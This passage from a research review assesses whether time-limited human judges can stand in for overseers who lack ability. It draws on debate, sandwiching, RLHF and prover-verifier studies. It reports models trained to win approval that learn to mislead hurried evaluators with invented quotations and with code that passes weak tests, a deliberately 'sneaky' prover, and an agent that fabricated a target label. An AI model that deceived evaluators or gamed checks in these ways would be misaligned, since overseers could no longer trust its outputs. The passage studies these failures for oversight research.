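Human judges were again ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, this time with models as the debaters. This supports the view that GPT-4's earlier failure was due to a lack of skill. When Khan and colleagues used the weaker models Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as debaters, human judges were less accurate, though on different questions. The 60 per cent baseline also comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. The model judge closed 63 per cent of the gap between its accuracy with no help and its accuracy with the story.

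More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If this holds for much stronger systems, an overseer who has to rely on persuasive advisers is better off with two who disagree.

Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67 per cent of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often even though the story contained a passage that would have settled the question. A judge who could read the story might have found that passage and would probably have understood it immediately.

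An information gap makes judges depend on debaters to find evidence, but leaves them able to understand it. A time gap makes them less dependent, because a hurried judge can still do some searching. Verified quotations help both kinds of judge, but they help little when a judge can't follow the evidence. For example, software can confirm that a line of a proof is quoted correctly, but a judge who doesn't understand the proof still can't tell whether that line follows from the one before.

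### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues object that hiding the text limits the judge artificially and can't fully test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. They used nine sets of questions, three of which came with a text that only the debaters could see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four language models of varying strength judged.

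| Type of question | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Better | Better for three judges, no better for the weakest |
| Text questions, nothing hidden | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Questions with images, nothing hidden | Better | No clear difference |

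On the hidden-text questions, every judge did best when it received the text. Debate made up for part of the performance that judges lost when the experimenters withheld the text. When the experimenters withheld nothing, judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but rarely better than with no help.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges here. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability, and Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the debates. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers train models more to answer questions directly than to judge debates. That would put debate at a disadvantage, and human judges might do better.

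The debaters' strength affected accuracy more clearly when the text was hidden. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on debaters for information they can't get themselves. If so, hiding the text makes judges depend on debaters more than a lack of skill does, at least when the judges are models. An overseer who can see everything may follow their own mistaken judgment instead of the debaters.

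When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. In the corresponding form of debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. On hidden-text questions, the consultant chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, and judges who had only the consultant were more accurate overall. Average accuracy can therefore be higher when judges defer to the consultant, even though oversight is most needed when the consultant is wrong.

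### Judges who lack knowledge or skill

Three studies from 2026 create the gap without hiding a text or setting a short time limit for reading one. In the October study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped laypeople without knowledge of the subject, while consultancy did not. The debate group happened to start about nine points below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of its gain may come from people who guessed both times and were luckier the second time. Another group read debates before discussing them, and its accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent from the reading alone. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real benefit more plausible.

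Among model judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 (not a statistically significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts that the laypeople lacked. The laypeople's handicap was therefore close to an information gap, although nobody had hidden anything from them.

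Lack of skill was a larger part of the handicap in the July study. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". They had small models judge expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. Judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time after reading a debate, no better than guessing between the two answers, and 57.0 per cent of the time when the two models gave their advice separately.

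Judges were right most often, 62.1 per cent of the time, when the stronger models worked together to resolve their disagreement and could change their minds. But this is weak evidence of the judges' ability to supervise. The two models almost always ended up agreeing, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues report. Always following the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time. The method also depends on the stronger models being generally honest, which an overseer can't take for granted.

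The May study by Elasky and colleagues shows that debate can help a judge who lacks skill. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. A critic then argued for its own assessment of whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers, so that approving everything would earn little credit. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

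Debate could help even when the gap in ability was large. On the grid puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5 per cent alone and its debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5 per cent, yet debate improved Flash's judgments by 14 points. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which a program fails or an example that a proposed rule doesn't fit. A judge may be able to check such a point even if it couldn't have found it. In these cases a lack of skill has much the same effect as a lack of time, because the judge mainly needs to know where to look.

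In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts for which it did its own checking fell from 67–82 per cent in consultancy to 16–31 per cent in debate. The study can't show which of the two conditions matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same ones.

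Recording whether judges check what they are told is also the best way to test the third premise. Experimenters could do this with hurried judges by logging which quotations they open, which words they search for, and whether they do so before or after reading an argument. A judge who spends the 90 seconds testing the debaters' claims relies on the debaters to know where to look, but one who searches for an answer independently and then ignores the debate is a poor stand-in for an overseer who could not have searched at all.

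## Timed readers helped by a model

In the debate and consultancy experiments, judges often heard from someone who had been told to defend a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues instead gave hurried readers a chat assistant that tried to help but often made mistakes. This was the first experiment to follow Cotra's sandwiching proposal. One of its two tasks had a time limit, and the other was hard because people lacked the knowledge, so its results can be used to compare a time gap with something closer to a capability gap.

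### Two tasks and one assistant

The timed task gave participants five minutes for each QuALITY question. The other task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which come largely from practice exams for high-school, university and professional students. This task had no time limit, but participants could not search the web. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful.

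In the timed task, the story was already in the chat window, where both the assistant and the participant could read it. The assistant didn't see the question unless the participant typed it in. When the five minutes ran out, the software submitted whatever answer the participant had selected.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone, so any practice effect would have raised the unaided scores and made the assistant look less useful. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which an overseer of a superhuman system could not. The researchers allowed this so that participants could learn which ways of using the assistant worked. They seem to have learned little, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 per cent on average between the first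 and second halves of the questions.

| Who answered | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model, best result | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| One person with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Reference | 93.5% | 90.0% |

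The model did best when it reasoned through each question 20 times and a second model picked the most promising attempt. A person with the assistant still scored about ten points higher on both tasks. The weighted vote gave more influence to more confident participants.

### Comparing the two gaps

The assistant closed 63 per cent of the gap for timed reading (28.2 of 44.9 points) and 55 per cent for exam questions (18.2 of 32.8 points). If these figures were reliable, they would give some support to the stand-in argument's fourth premise, because the same kind of help would have worked about equally well across both gaps. There are several reasons to treat them as only suggestive:

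- Different people did the two tasks, and the results for each come from only four of them.
- The assisted and unassisted questions were separate samples of 100, so luck in the draw could move each gain by several points.
- The tasks differ in more than the kind of gap. Readers had a text in which to check the assistant's claims, and exam participants had nothing.
- The reference scores come from elsewhere. The 93.5 per cent for QuALITY is the measured vote of three new untimed readers, but the 90 per cent for MMLU is its creators' guess at what a committee of experts would score.

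If those experts would score 85 per cent, the share for exam questions would be about 65 per cent, slightly higher than the share for reading.

The QuALITY reference score comes from a vote, so it makes sense to compare it with other votes. On that basis, the shares are 83 per cent for reading and 50 per cent for the exams, a much larger difference. With the assistant, a vote scored nine points higher than a single participant in the reading task, but less than three points higher in the exams.

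Voting corrects mistakes that only some of the voters make. Perhaps each hurried reader missed a different passage, while the exam participants believed the same false claims from the same model. Someone could test this explanation by counting how often several participants accepted the same false claim in their conversations. Without the assistant, voting helped on the exams and hardly at all on the stories, presumably because people know different things about exam subjects, while hurried readers often had to guess. With 100 questions per condition, these patterns depend on only a few answers.

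### The reader who beat the limit

Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each task from their results. On QuALITY, the excluded participant scored 89 per cent alone within five minutes, while the others averaged 49. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84 per cent alone, while the others averaged 57. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but concluded from their other dealings with the two participants that the first was unusually good at speed-reading and the second at trivia.

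The fast reader did nearly as well as a typical QuALITY reader with no time limit. Reading a 5,000-word story in five minutes means reading 1,000 words a minute, three to six times the ordinary speed that Bowman and colleagues assume. A five-minute limit creates a gap only for people who read at roughly ordinary speed. Cutting the limit to one minute would probably restore the gap for a faster reader, but a shorter limit would not create one for someone who already knows the answers to an exam.

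The researchers excluded these two because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide, and both scored higher alone than the model's best result. They acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help at all. It also affects the average gain, because someone who scores 89 per cent alone can improve by at most 11 points. With all five readers included, the average gain would have been at most 25 points instead of 28. On MMLU, it would have been at most about 18 points, almost the same as the reported gain.

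Excluding the fast reader matters more if the experiment is meant to represent reviewers who are actually short of time, because an organisation with five such reviewers would want to give the fast one most of the work. If the time limit instead stands in for the gap between overseer and model, the exclusion is reasonable, but it would be safer to base it on a separate test before the experiment. Bowman and colleagues used the same unaided scores to decide whom to exclude and to calculate the baseline, which tends to lower the baseline.

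### Searching the story for the assistant's quotes

Exam participants often checked whether the assistant's answers were consistent. They asked it to define the terms in a question, cleared its memory with a reset button, and then asked separately whether each answer option was true or false. They trusted it less if it contradicted itself. They reset it an average of 2.0 times per question, compared with 0.1 for the hurried readers.

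The hurried readers asked for quotations and searched the story for them. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned something distinctive, such as a "radium gun", that they could search for. In one conversation, the question was what bad consequence a night in a pleasure palace had for a space captain called Dennis, and one wrong option was that he had been mugged. The participant asked the assistant whether Dennis ever gets mugged. It said yes, then described his revenge on a space pirate. Even without knowing the story, the participant could see that this explanation didn't support the answer.

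Bowman and colleagues also report fewer turns of conversation with the time limit, 6.3 compared with 10.9, and think the limit explains much of the difference in both turns and resets. The difference in turns may be much smaller, however. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and counted only the messages that people wrote, they found about 4.5 per question on QuALITY and 4.8 on MMLU. The difference in resets is large enough to take seriously, but the time limit may not be the only cause, because someone who can look up a claim in the text has less need to question the assistant about it.

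Readers can check a quotation easily because they have the whole story and the relevant sentence is in plain English. An overseer of a superhuman system will sometimes be in that position, for example when checking whether a contract contains a certain clause. But the hurried readers already ran into the limits of this method on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message is, which no quotation can settle by itself. They found the assistant less reliable on these questions, where its answers tended to contain made-up details or rely on weak evidence.

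The exam participants' method would probably fail sooner. It catches a model whose mistakes are inconsistent, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

There is newer evidence that quotations are a good form of help even when the adviser is often wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They had no time limit per sentence, but took about four minutes each. An AI fact-checker had already judged the sentences, and the researchers looked at the 280 it was least sure about:

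- People who worked alone were right 69.3 per cent of the time.
- With the fact-checker's search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, they were right 73.3 per cent of the time. The quotations helped when the fact-checker's own verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.
- When people also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did better where it was right but worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

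The fact-checker was right on only 60.5 per cent of these sentences, so people were working with a weaker adviser rather than a superhuman one. With practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult ones.

### How sure the participants were

| Task | Help | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
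|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, five minutes | None | 38% | 48.6% | 17 |
| QuALITY, five minutes | Assistant | 75% | 76.8% | 7 |
| MMLU, no limit | None | 54% | 57.2% | 6 |
| MMLU, no limit | Assistant | 80% | 75.4% | 12 |

The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident people said they were and how often they were right, across five levels of confidence. Hurried readers were underconfident when they worked alone, but with the assistant their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Exam participants started out well calibrated and became overconfident with the assistant's help.

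This is what we would expect if the readers could check the assistant's claims and the exam participants couldn't. It is also a reason to doubt that hurried readers are a good stand-in for overseers who lack knowledge, even if both groups gain about the same in accuracy. An organisation can send doubtful cases for a second look only if its overseers know which cases are doubtful. The calibration figures are rough, though, because each task had four people and the calibration error counts every confidence level equally, however few answers it contains.

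Combining the participants' votes often produced overconfidence. With the assistant's help, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 89 of the 100 reading questions and was right on 88 per cent of these. On the exams, it reached that maximum on 84 questions and was right on 81 per cent of them. So about 11 of the 14 wrong verdicts on reading, and 16 of the 22 on exams, were given with 99 per cent confidence. The formula multiplies people's probabilities as if their mistakes were independent, although all four voters had consulted the same assistant. Under this formula, four people who are each 80 per cent sure of an answer make the vote almost certain.

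### Catching mistakes or pooling knowledge

A person and a model can do better together than either alone even if the person catches none of the model's mistakes. Suppose exam participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. Given their unaided score of 57.2 per cent, they would have known about 43 per cent of the answers. If they answered those questions themselves and copied the model's direct answer to all the others, and the model was right on 57.2 per cent of those too, they would score 75.6 per cent, close to the 75.4 per cent they actually scored with the model's help.

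The same strategy would give the hurried readers 72 per cent, about five points less than they scored. They may have gained the extra points by checking the assistant against the text, or by asking it better questions. These estimates for copying are on the high side, because they assume that people can always tell which questions they can answer, and that the other questions are no harder for the model. Still, the exam result is weak evidence that people without the relevant knowledge can supervise a model that has it.

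Recchia and colleagues suspected something similar from the conversations. On MMLU, participants wrote an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't. This fits a strategy of answering what one knows and deferring on the rest, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions. On QuALITY, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

They then ran an experiment in which participants would have little knowledge to contribute. They asked 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. There was no strict time limit, and people took a median of seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent after they talked to a model, but the model's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both options. This didn't improve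 their accuracy overall, although they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong.

How much people can add therefore depends on how much they know that the model doesn't. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a mathematical model of a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's. A perfectly rational person never does worse with the AI than the AI does alone. Someone who misjudges how far to trust the AI can do worse, and a more capable AI can then make the team less accurate. In data from 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o alone did better than the workers it was helping. With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the team and the AI alone did about equally well.

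People can still help a model when the questions suit them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), experienced quiz players worked with AI teammates on questions written so that each side's strengths would make up for the other's weaknesses. The teams beat both the players alone and the AI systems alone. Hurried readers of a short story no longer have such an advantage over current models.

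### Later studies with a time limit

Few later studies combine sandwiching with a strict time limit. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, uses non-experts who want a piece of software but can't fully specify or check what the model plans to build. When researchers limit people's time, the limits are usually longer than five minutes and serve different purposes.

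*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) set 32 university graduates a limit of 20 minutes per question. They answered difficult maths and English-reading questions alone, judged pairs of a model's answers, or judged pairs of the model's critiques of such answers. The researchers enforced the limit only through deadlines for whole batches, and some average times reached 25 minutes.

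On the English questions, participants alone took 22 minutes on average and got 34 per cent right. They lacked the necessary English, and more time would probably not have helped much. When they judged answers from the larger of two models, they were right 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for the model itself. On the maths questions, they beat the same model by 5.5 points. Both margins are smaller than the ten points in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Judging critiques instead of answers raised accuracy on the maths questions from 68.8 to 70.3 per cent, a difference of one question in 64.

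In one study of office work, the time limit represented an actual shortage of time. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to complete, with an AI agent, a hiring test that normally allows several days. The task was to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. Left to itself, the agent made up a label from some of the variables and then used the same variables to predict it, so the resulting model's apparent accuracy of over 90 per cent was meaningless. Of the 20 finished notebooks, 11 contained this flaw, even though the instructions warned that the label was missing.

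Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in an invalid solution. Experts more often left the task unfinished to examine the agent's work. A time limit thus forces people to choose between checking and producing. The hurried readers of QuALITY didn't face this choice in the same way because they only had to produce a verdict. Ma and colleagues had no group with more time, so their study can't show how many of the 11 people would have found the flaw without the limit.

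Researchers can also measure how long reviewers take. In the simulated court review in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, an assistant that cited the case documents raised accuracy by 5.3 points and cut the time per requirement by over a quarter. The reviewers could already do the work, since their accuracy started at about 88 per cent. Under a literal time limit, reviewers like these need help working faster.

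When people lack knowledge, extra time can make them surer of a wrong answer. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to questions on the same subjects, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. The research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, and their own final answers were right 73 to 74 per cent of the time. Ten others who did the research without seeing any AI answers also scored 73 per cent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

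In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with access to several models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that experts also answered. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores don't show what experts could do with unlimited time.

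## Timed evaluators and a model trained to win approval

If people who are short of time approve wrong answers that sound right, training on their judgments may favour such answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models to win approval, then gave people limited time to evaluate outputs from before and after the training.

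The time limit here mostly represents a real limit on evaluators' time. Much of the feedback developers collect comes from anonymous users who, as Wen and colleagues note, may spend about a minute on a judgment.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways of scoring an output:

- **Correctness** is what developers really want. It usually takes experts without a time limit to establish it, which costs too much for large-scale training. For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY's untimed labels. For the programming task they used unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare the result with the right one.
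- **Human approval** is the verdict of individual people with limited time.
- **The training reward** is an automatic score that imitates human approval.

Training pushes up the automatic score, and the experiment measured what happened to correctness and approval.

The researchers tried two rewards when training on the reading task. One came from a model trained to imitate judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected, without a time limit, of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other, more general one came from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

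For programming, there were too few human judgments to learn from. Wen and colleagues observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, which was almost as high as the correlation between two people (0.63) and higher than that between actual correctness and people's verdicts (0.49).

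### Approval before and after training

Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question to consider the two options, the whole story, and the model's choice and argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers drew 250 questions from each dataset and didn't tell evaluators which version of the model had produced each output.

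| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluator error | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False approvals are the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on reward design, cites figures from the study in which correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

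Comparing the rises in approval and error shows which kind of mistake became more common. A wrong approval raises both, while a wrong rejection adds an error and removes an approval. If correctness stayed the same, about 10.8 points of the 15.6-point rise in error under the task-specific reward came from extra wrong approvals and 4.8 from extra wrong rejections. In the other two settings, nearly all the extra errors were wrong approvals.

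After the model's task-specific training, evaluators did worse than chance, although they had the story in front of them. This is partly because "not sure" counted as disagreeing with the model, so it was scored as wrong whenever the model was right. But in the first New York debate study, judges who had only the story and 90 seconds were right about two thirds of the time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had twice as long and were right less than 60 per cent of the time even before the model's training. They might have done better by ignoring the model, though the two studies used different people and questions, and Wen and colleagues had no group that worked without the model's argument.

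Between 71 and 76 per cent of the reading evaluators and nine of the ten programmers made more errors after the model's training (p = 0.003 for each reading reward and 0.049 for programming), so the rise in error was not due to a few gullible people. However, each false-approval rate is based on only about a hundred questions, so chance could move it by about ten points either way.

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs. Before training, the reading-comprehension model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which made its mistake easier to notice. After training, it kept to one line of argument. It invented quotations both before and after training, but the later ones fitted its answer better.

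### Passing the tests a person would write

Evaluators spent an average of 540 of the 600 seconds allowed on programs the model wrote before the training, and 558 on programs it wrote afterward. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the later programs, but still made more mistakes in judging them.

Wen and colleagues describe a program that passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The evaluator was certain the program was correct. It would have had about a one in 200 chance of passing four official tests picked at random. The researchers selected this case as an illustration, but it shows that people's own tests can be much easier than the official ones. An extra hour of writing similar tests might not have exposed the fault.

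More time might have helped evaluators read the code. After the training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow them had to rely on tests. Before the training, evaluators could often spot a suspicious line, such as one that would crash on a short input, but the trained model wrote fewer of these.

Wen and colleagues also adapted an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations, but it did no better. It had almost perfectly recognised bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, yet it was little better than guessing on programs from the model trained to win approval.

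Unit tests have some advantages over readers' votes as a source of correct answers. They give the same result every time they are run on a program, and arguments and coding style don't affect them. The problems in this dataset have 34 tests on average, written by people who had no time limit. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought of. An evaluator is then marked wrong for noticing the fault and right for missing it. A label based on readers' votes can be wrong in either direction, but unit tests are more likely to pass a bad program than to fail a good one, so the study may have missed some false approvals.

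### How much depends on the time limit

On the reading task, the time limit constrained evaluators, who used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, whereas most judges in the New York debate studies stopped well before their limit.

The time limit was the same before and after the training, though, so the limit alone can't explain the rise in errors. In a further test on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the models directly on correctness. Under the same time limits, the models then gave more correct answers, and false approvals rose much less. On the reading task, false approvals rose less partly because the training didn't improve the model's explanations, which left many evaluators unsure.

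The training reward didn't need to come from hurried people. The task-specific reading reward produced the largest rise in error, even though it imitated judges who had no time limit. Those judges couldn't see the story, and the model learned to exploit that.

It is still unknown whether unhurried evaluators would have been fooled as often. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, and they suggest that others study more and less capable evaluators. An experimenter could show outputs from before and after the training to two groups, one with three minutes and one with an hour. If false approvals rose only in the hurried group, the cause would be a shortage of time. If they rose equally in both groups, that would suggest a cause closer to a lack of ability. On the reading task, most of the rise would probably disappear with an hour, because evaluators who read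 the whole story would be likely to notice an invented quotation. The result for programs is harder to predict.

### What the trained model could read

The reading result has a more serious weakness than the untested time limit. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and attributed much of the effect to major bugs in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

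The reward models never saw the story, and the model in training saw only its beginning, cut to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of an average QuALITY text. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the shortened one didn't contain enough to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound right to reward models that couldn't check its answers.

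When they reran the training with the original code and the general reward, the reward again rose while correctness fell slightly. Their trained models also settled on one letter, A or B, and chose it in about 98 per cent of answers. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. After these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

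A third run used the newer model and kept the reasoning, but the stories were shortened and withheld as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the drop in correctness also depended on the older model or its prompt.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time may still defend its wrong answers more persuasively than before, and nobody has checked whether people working under a time limit would catch them. The researchers also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward, although the reward model used for it wasn't given the story either.

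The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model's 384-token output limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But the other descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running real tests. Nobody has yet repeated this part with those limits removed.

Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the design as intentional, because realistic human evaluation involves limited information and shortened texts. On this view, a judge without the text represents a judge without the time to read it. That is fair for a rater who spends a minute on a long document and checks nothing, but it doesn't fit the study's own evaluators, who could search the whole story for three minutes. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding the story from the model.

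Because the model saw only shortened stories, it knew less than the evaluators, who had the full text. The trained model answered two-option questions correctly about half the time, so it knew almost nothing that would help to answer them. A superhuman system, by contrast, would know more than its overseer. The reading result is still a warning, since a model that mostly didn't know the answer learned to persuade people who could have looked it up. *The Policy Cliff* cites the result as evidence about ordinary training, but it is weak evidence for that. Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

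### Forty-five seconds with a maths solution

Training can also make a model's work easier for hurried people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems in writing. By legibility they mean how easily someone can tell whether a solution is right. Their method repeats three steps:

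1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

To measure legibility to people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution, without paper or a calculator. The instructions warned that they might not have time to read everything and that "this is by design". The paper doesn't explain the choice of 45 seconds, but some limit was probably necessary. Most adults can check grade-school arithmetic if they have long enough, so without a limit the contractors might have judged clear and muddled solutions equally accurately. The limit serves to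 make differences in clarity visible as differences in accuracy, not to copy a real deadline or stand in for low ability.

After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, Kirchner and colleagues had 15,983 judgments. When they trained the prover only to get the right answer, contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained prover. With the helpful prover, contractors' accuracy rose from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. Its gain in problems solved was about half of what training for correctness alone achieves.

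Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but this result comes from a flawed pilot. The ten contractors had one minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, and practice could have made it look smaller than it was.

The length of the solutions could explain part of the main result. As the researchers trained the prover for correctness alone, its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. A person can read perhaps 190 words in 45 seconds, and the sample task in the contractors' instructions has more than 200, not counting a long chain of sums. Some contractors may have failed because they never reached the faulty step. But late in training the solutions were also largely unintelligible, so length isn't the whole explanation. An experimenter could separate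 the effects of length and unintelligibility by allowing a fixed number of seconds per word.

The study matters for the stand-in argument because its verifier, built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, lacked ability, while its contractors lacked time. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover to write solutions that the verifier could check, and were surprised that these were also easier for the hurried contractors. This is some evidence that what helps a judge who lacks ability also helps one who lacks time. But the stand-in argument depends on the reverse, that what helps people who lack time also helps overseers who lack ability. Orderly steps may be all that a hurried adult needs to check school arithmetic, but they may not be enough for someone who doesn't understand the mathematics.

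Kirchner and colleagues also tried training closer to Wen and colleagues', rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. People's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it can't show that this kind of training is harmless. The training also differed in an important way, because Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier on the prover's tricks after each round, while Wen and colleagues used a fixed reward.

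Training for legibility made the prover somewhat less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solution in a checkable form. The rewritten version must keep the original answer, even if that answer is wrong. The translator could make a bad solution look tidy to a hurried evaluator, so the game also has to train it not to do this.

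### Mistaken approval without a stopwatch

People can also approve the wrong thing because the relevant facts arrive later. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), participants consulted a model in a simulated marketplace, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. They then received further information and rated their satisfaction again. A model trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 at first, slightly more than one trained on ratings given with hindsight, but its score fell sharply in the second rating. The model trained with hindsight kept a score of 3.71. More time to think before the first rating would probably have changed little, because the participants lacked information.

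A judge who lacks knowledge can fail in a similar way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* had one model question another about 513 very difficult exam questions. When a Claude Haiku model questioned a Claude Sonnet model, it accepted 32.1 per cent of the false initial answers unchanged, but only 25.0 per cent of the true ones. The difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's acceptance of an answer was clearly no sign that it was true. One possible explanation is that Haiku challenged only the claims it partly understood. In a pairing of GPT and Gemini models, by contrast, the questioner accepted 73.5 per cent of true answers and 36.9 per cent of false ones.

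If developers know how careful their evaluators are, they may be able to use that knowledge in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) attaches a label to each training example indicating how strict its evaluator is, then asks the model to perform for a strict one. In an experiment with a flawed reward, ordinary training left the model agreeing with 47.9 per cent of false claims, about the same as before training. With the labels, the rate fell to 21.6 per cent on average, although three of the nine training runs didn't learn to use them. The experiment didn't involve timed human evaluators, but the number of minutes an evaluator had would be an obvious label to try.

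## Whether less time is like less ability

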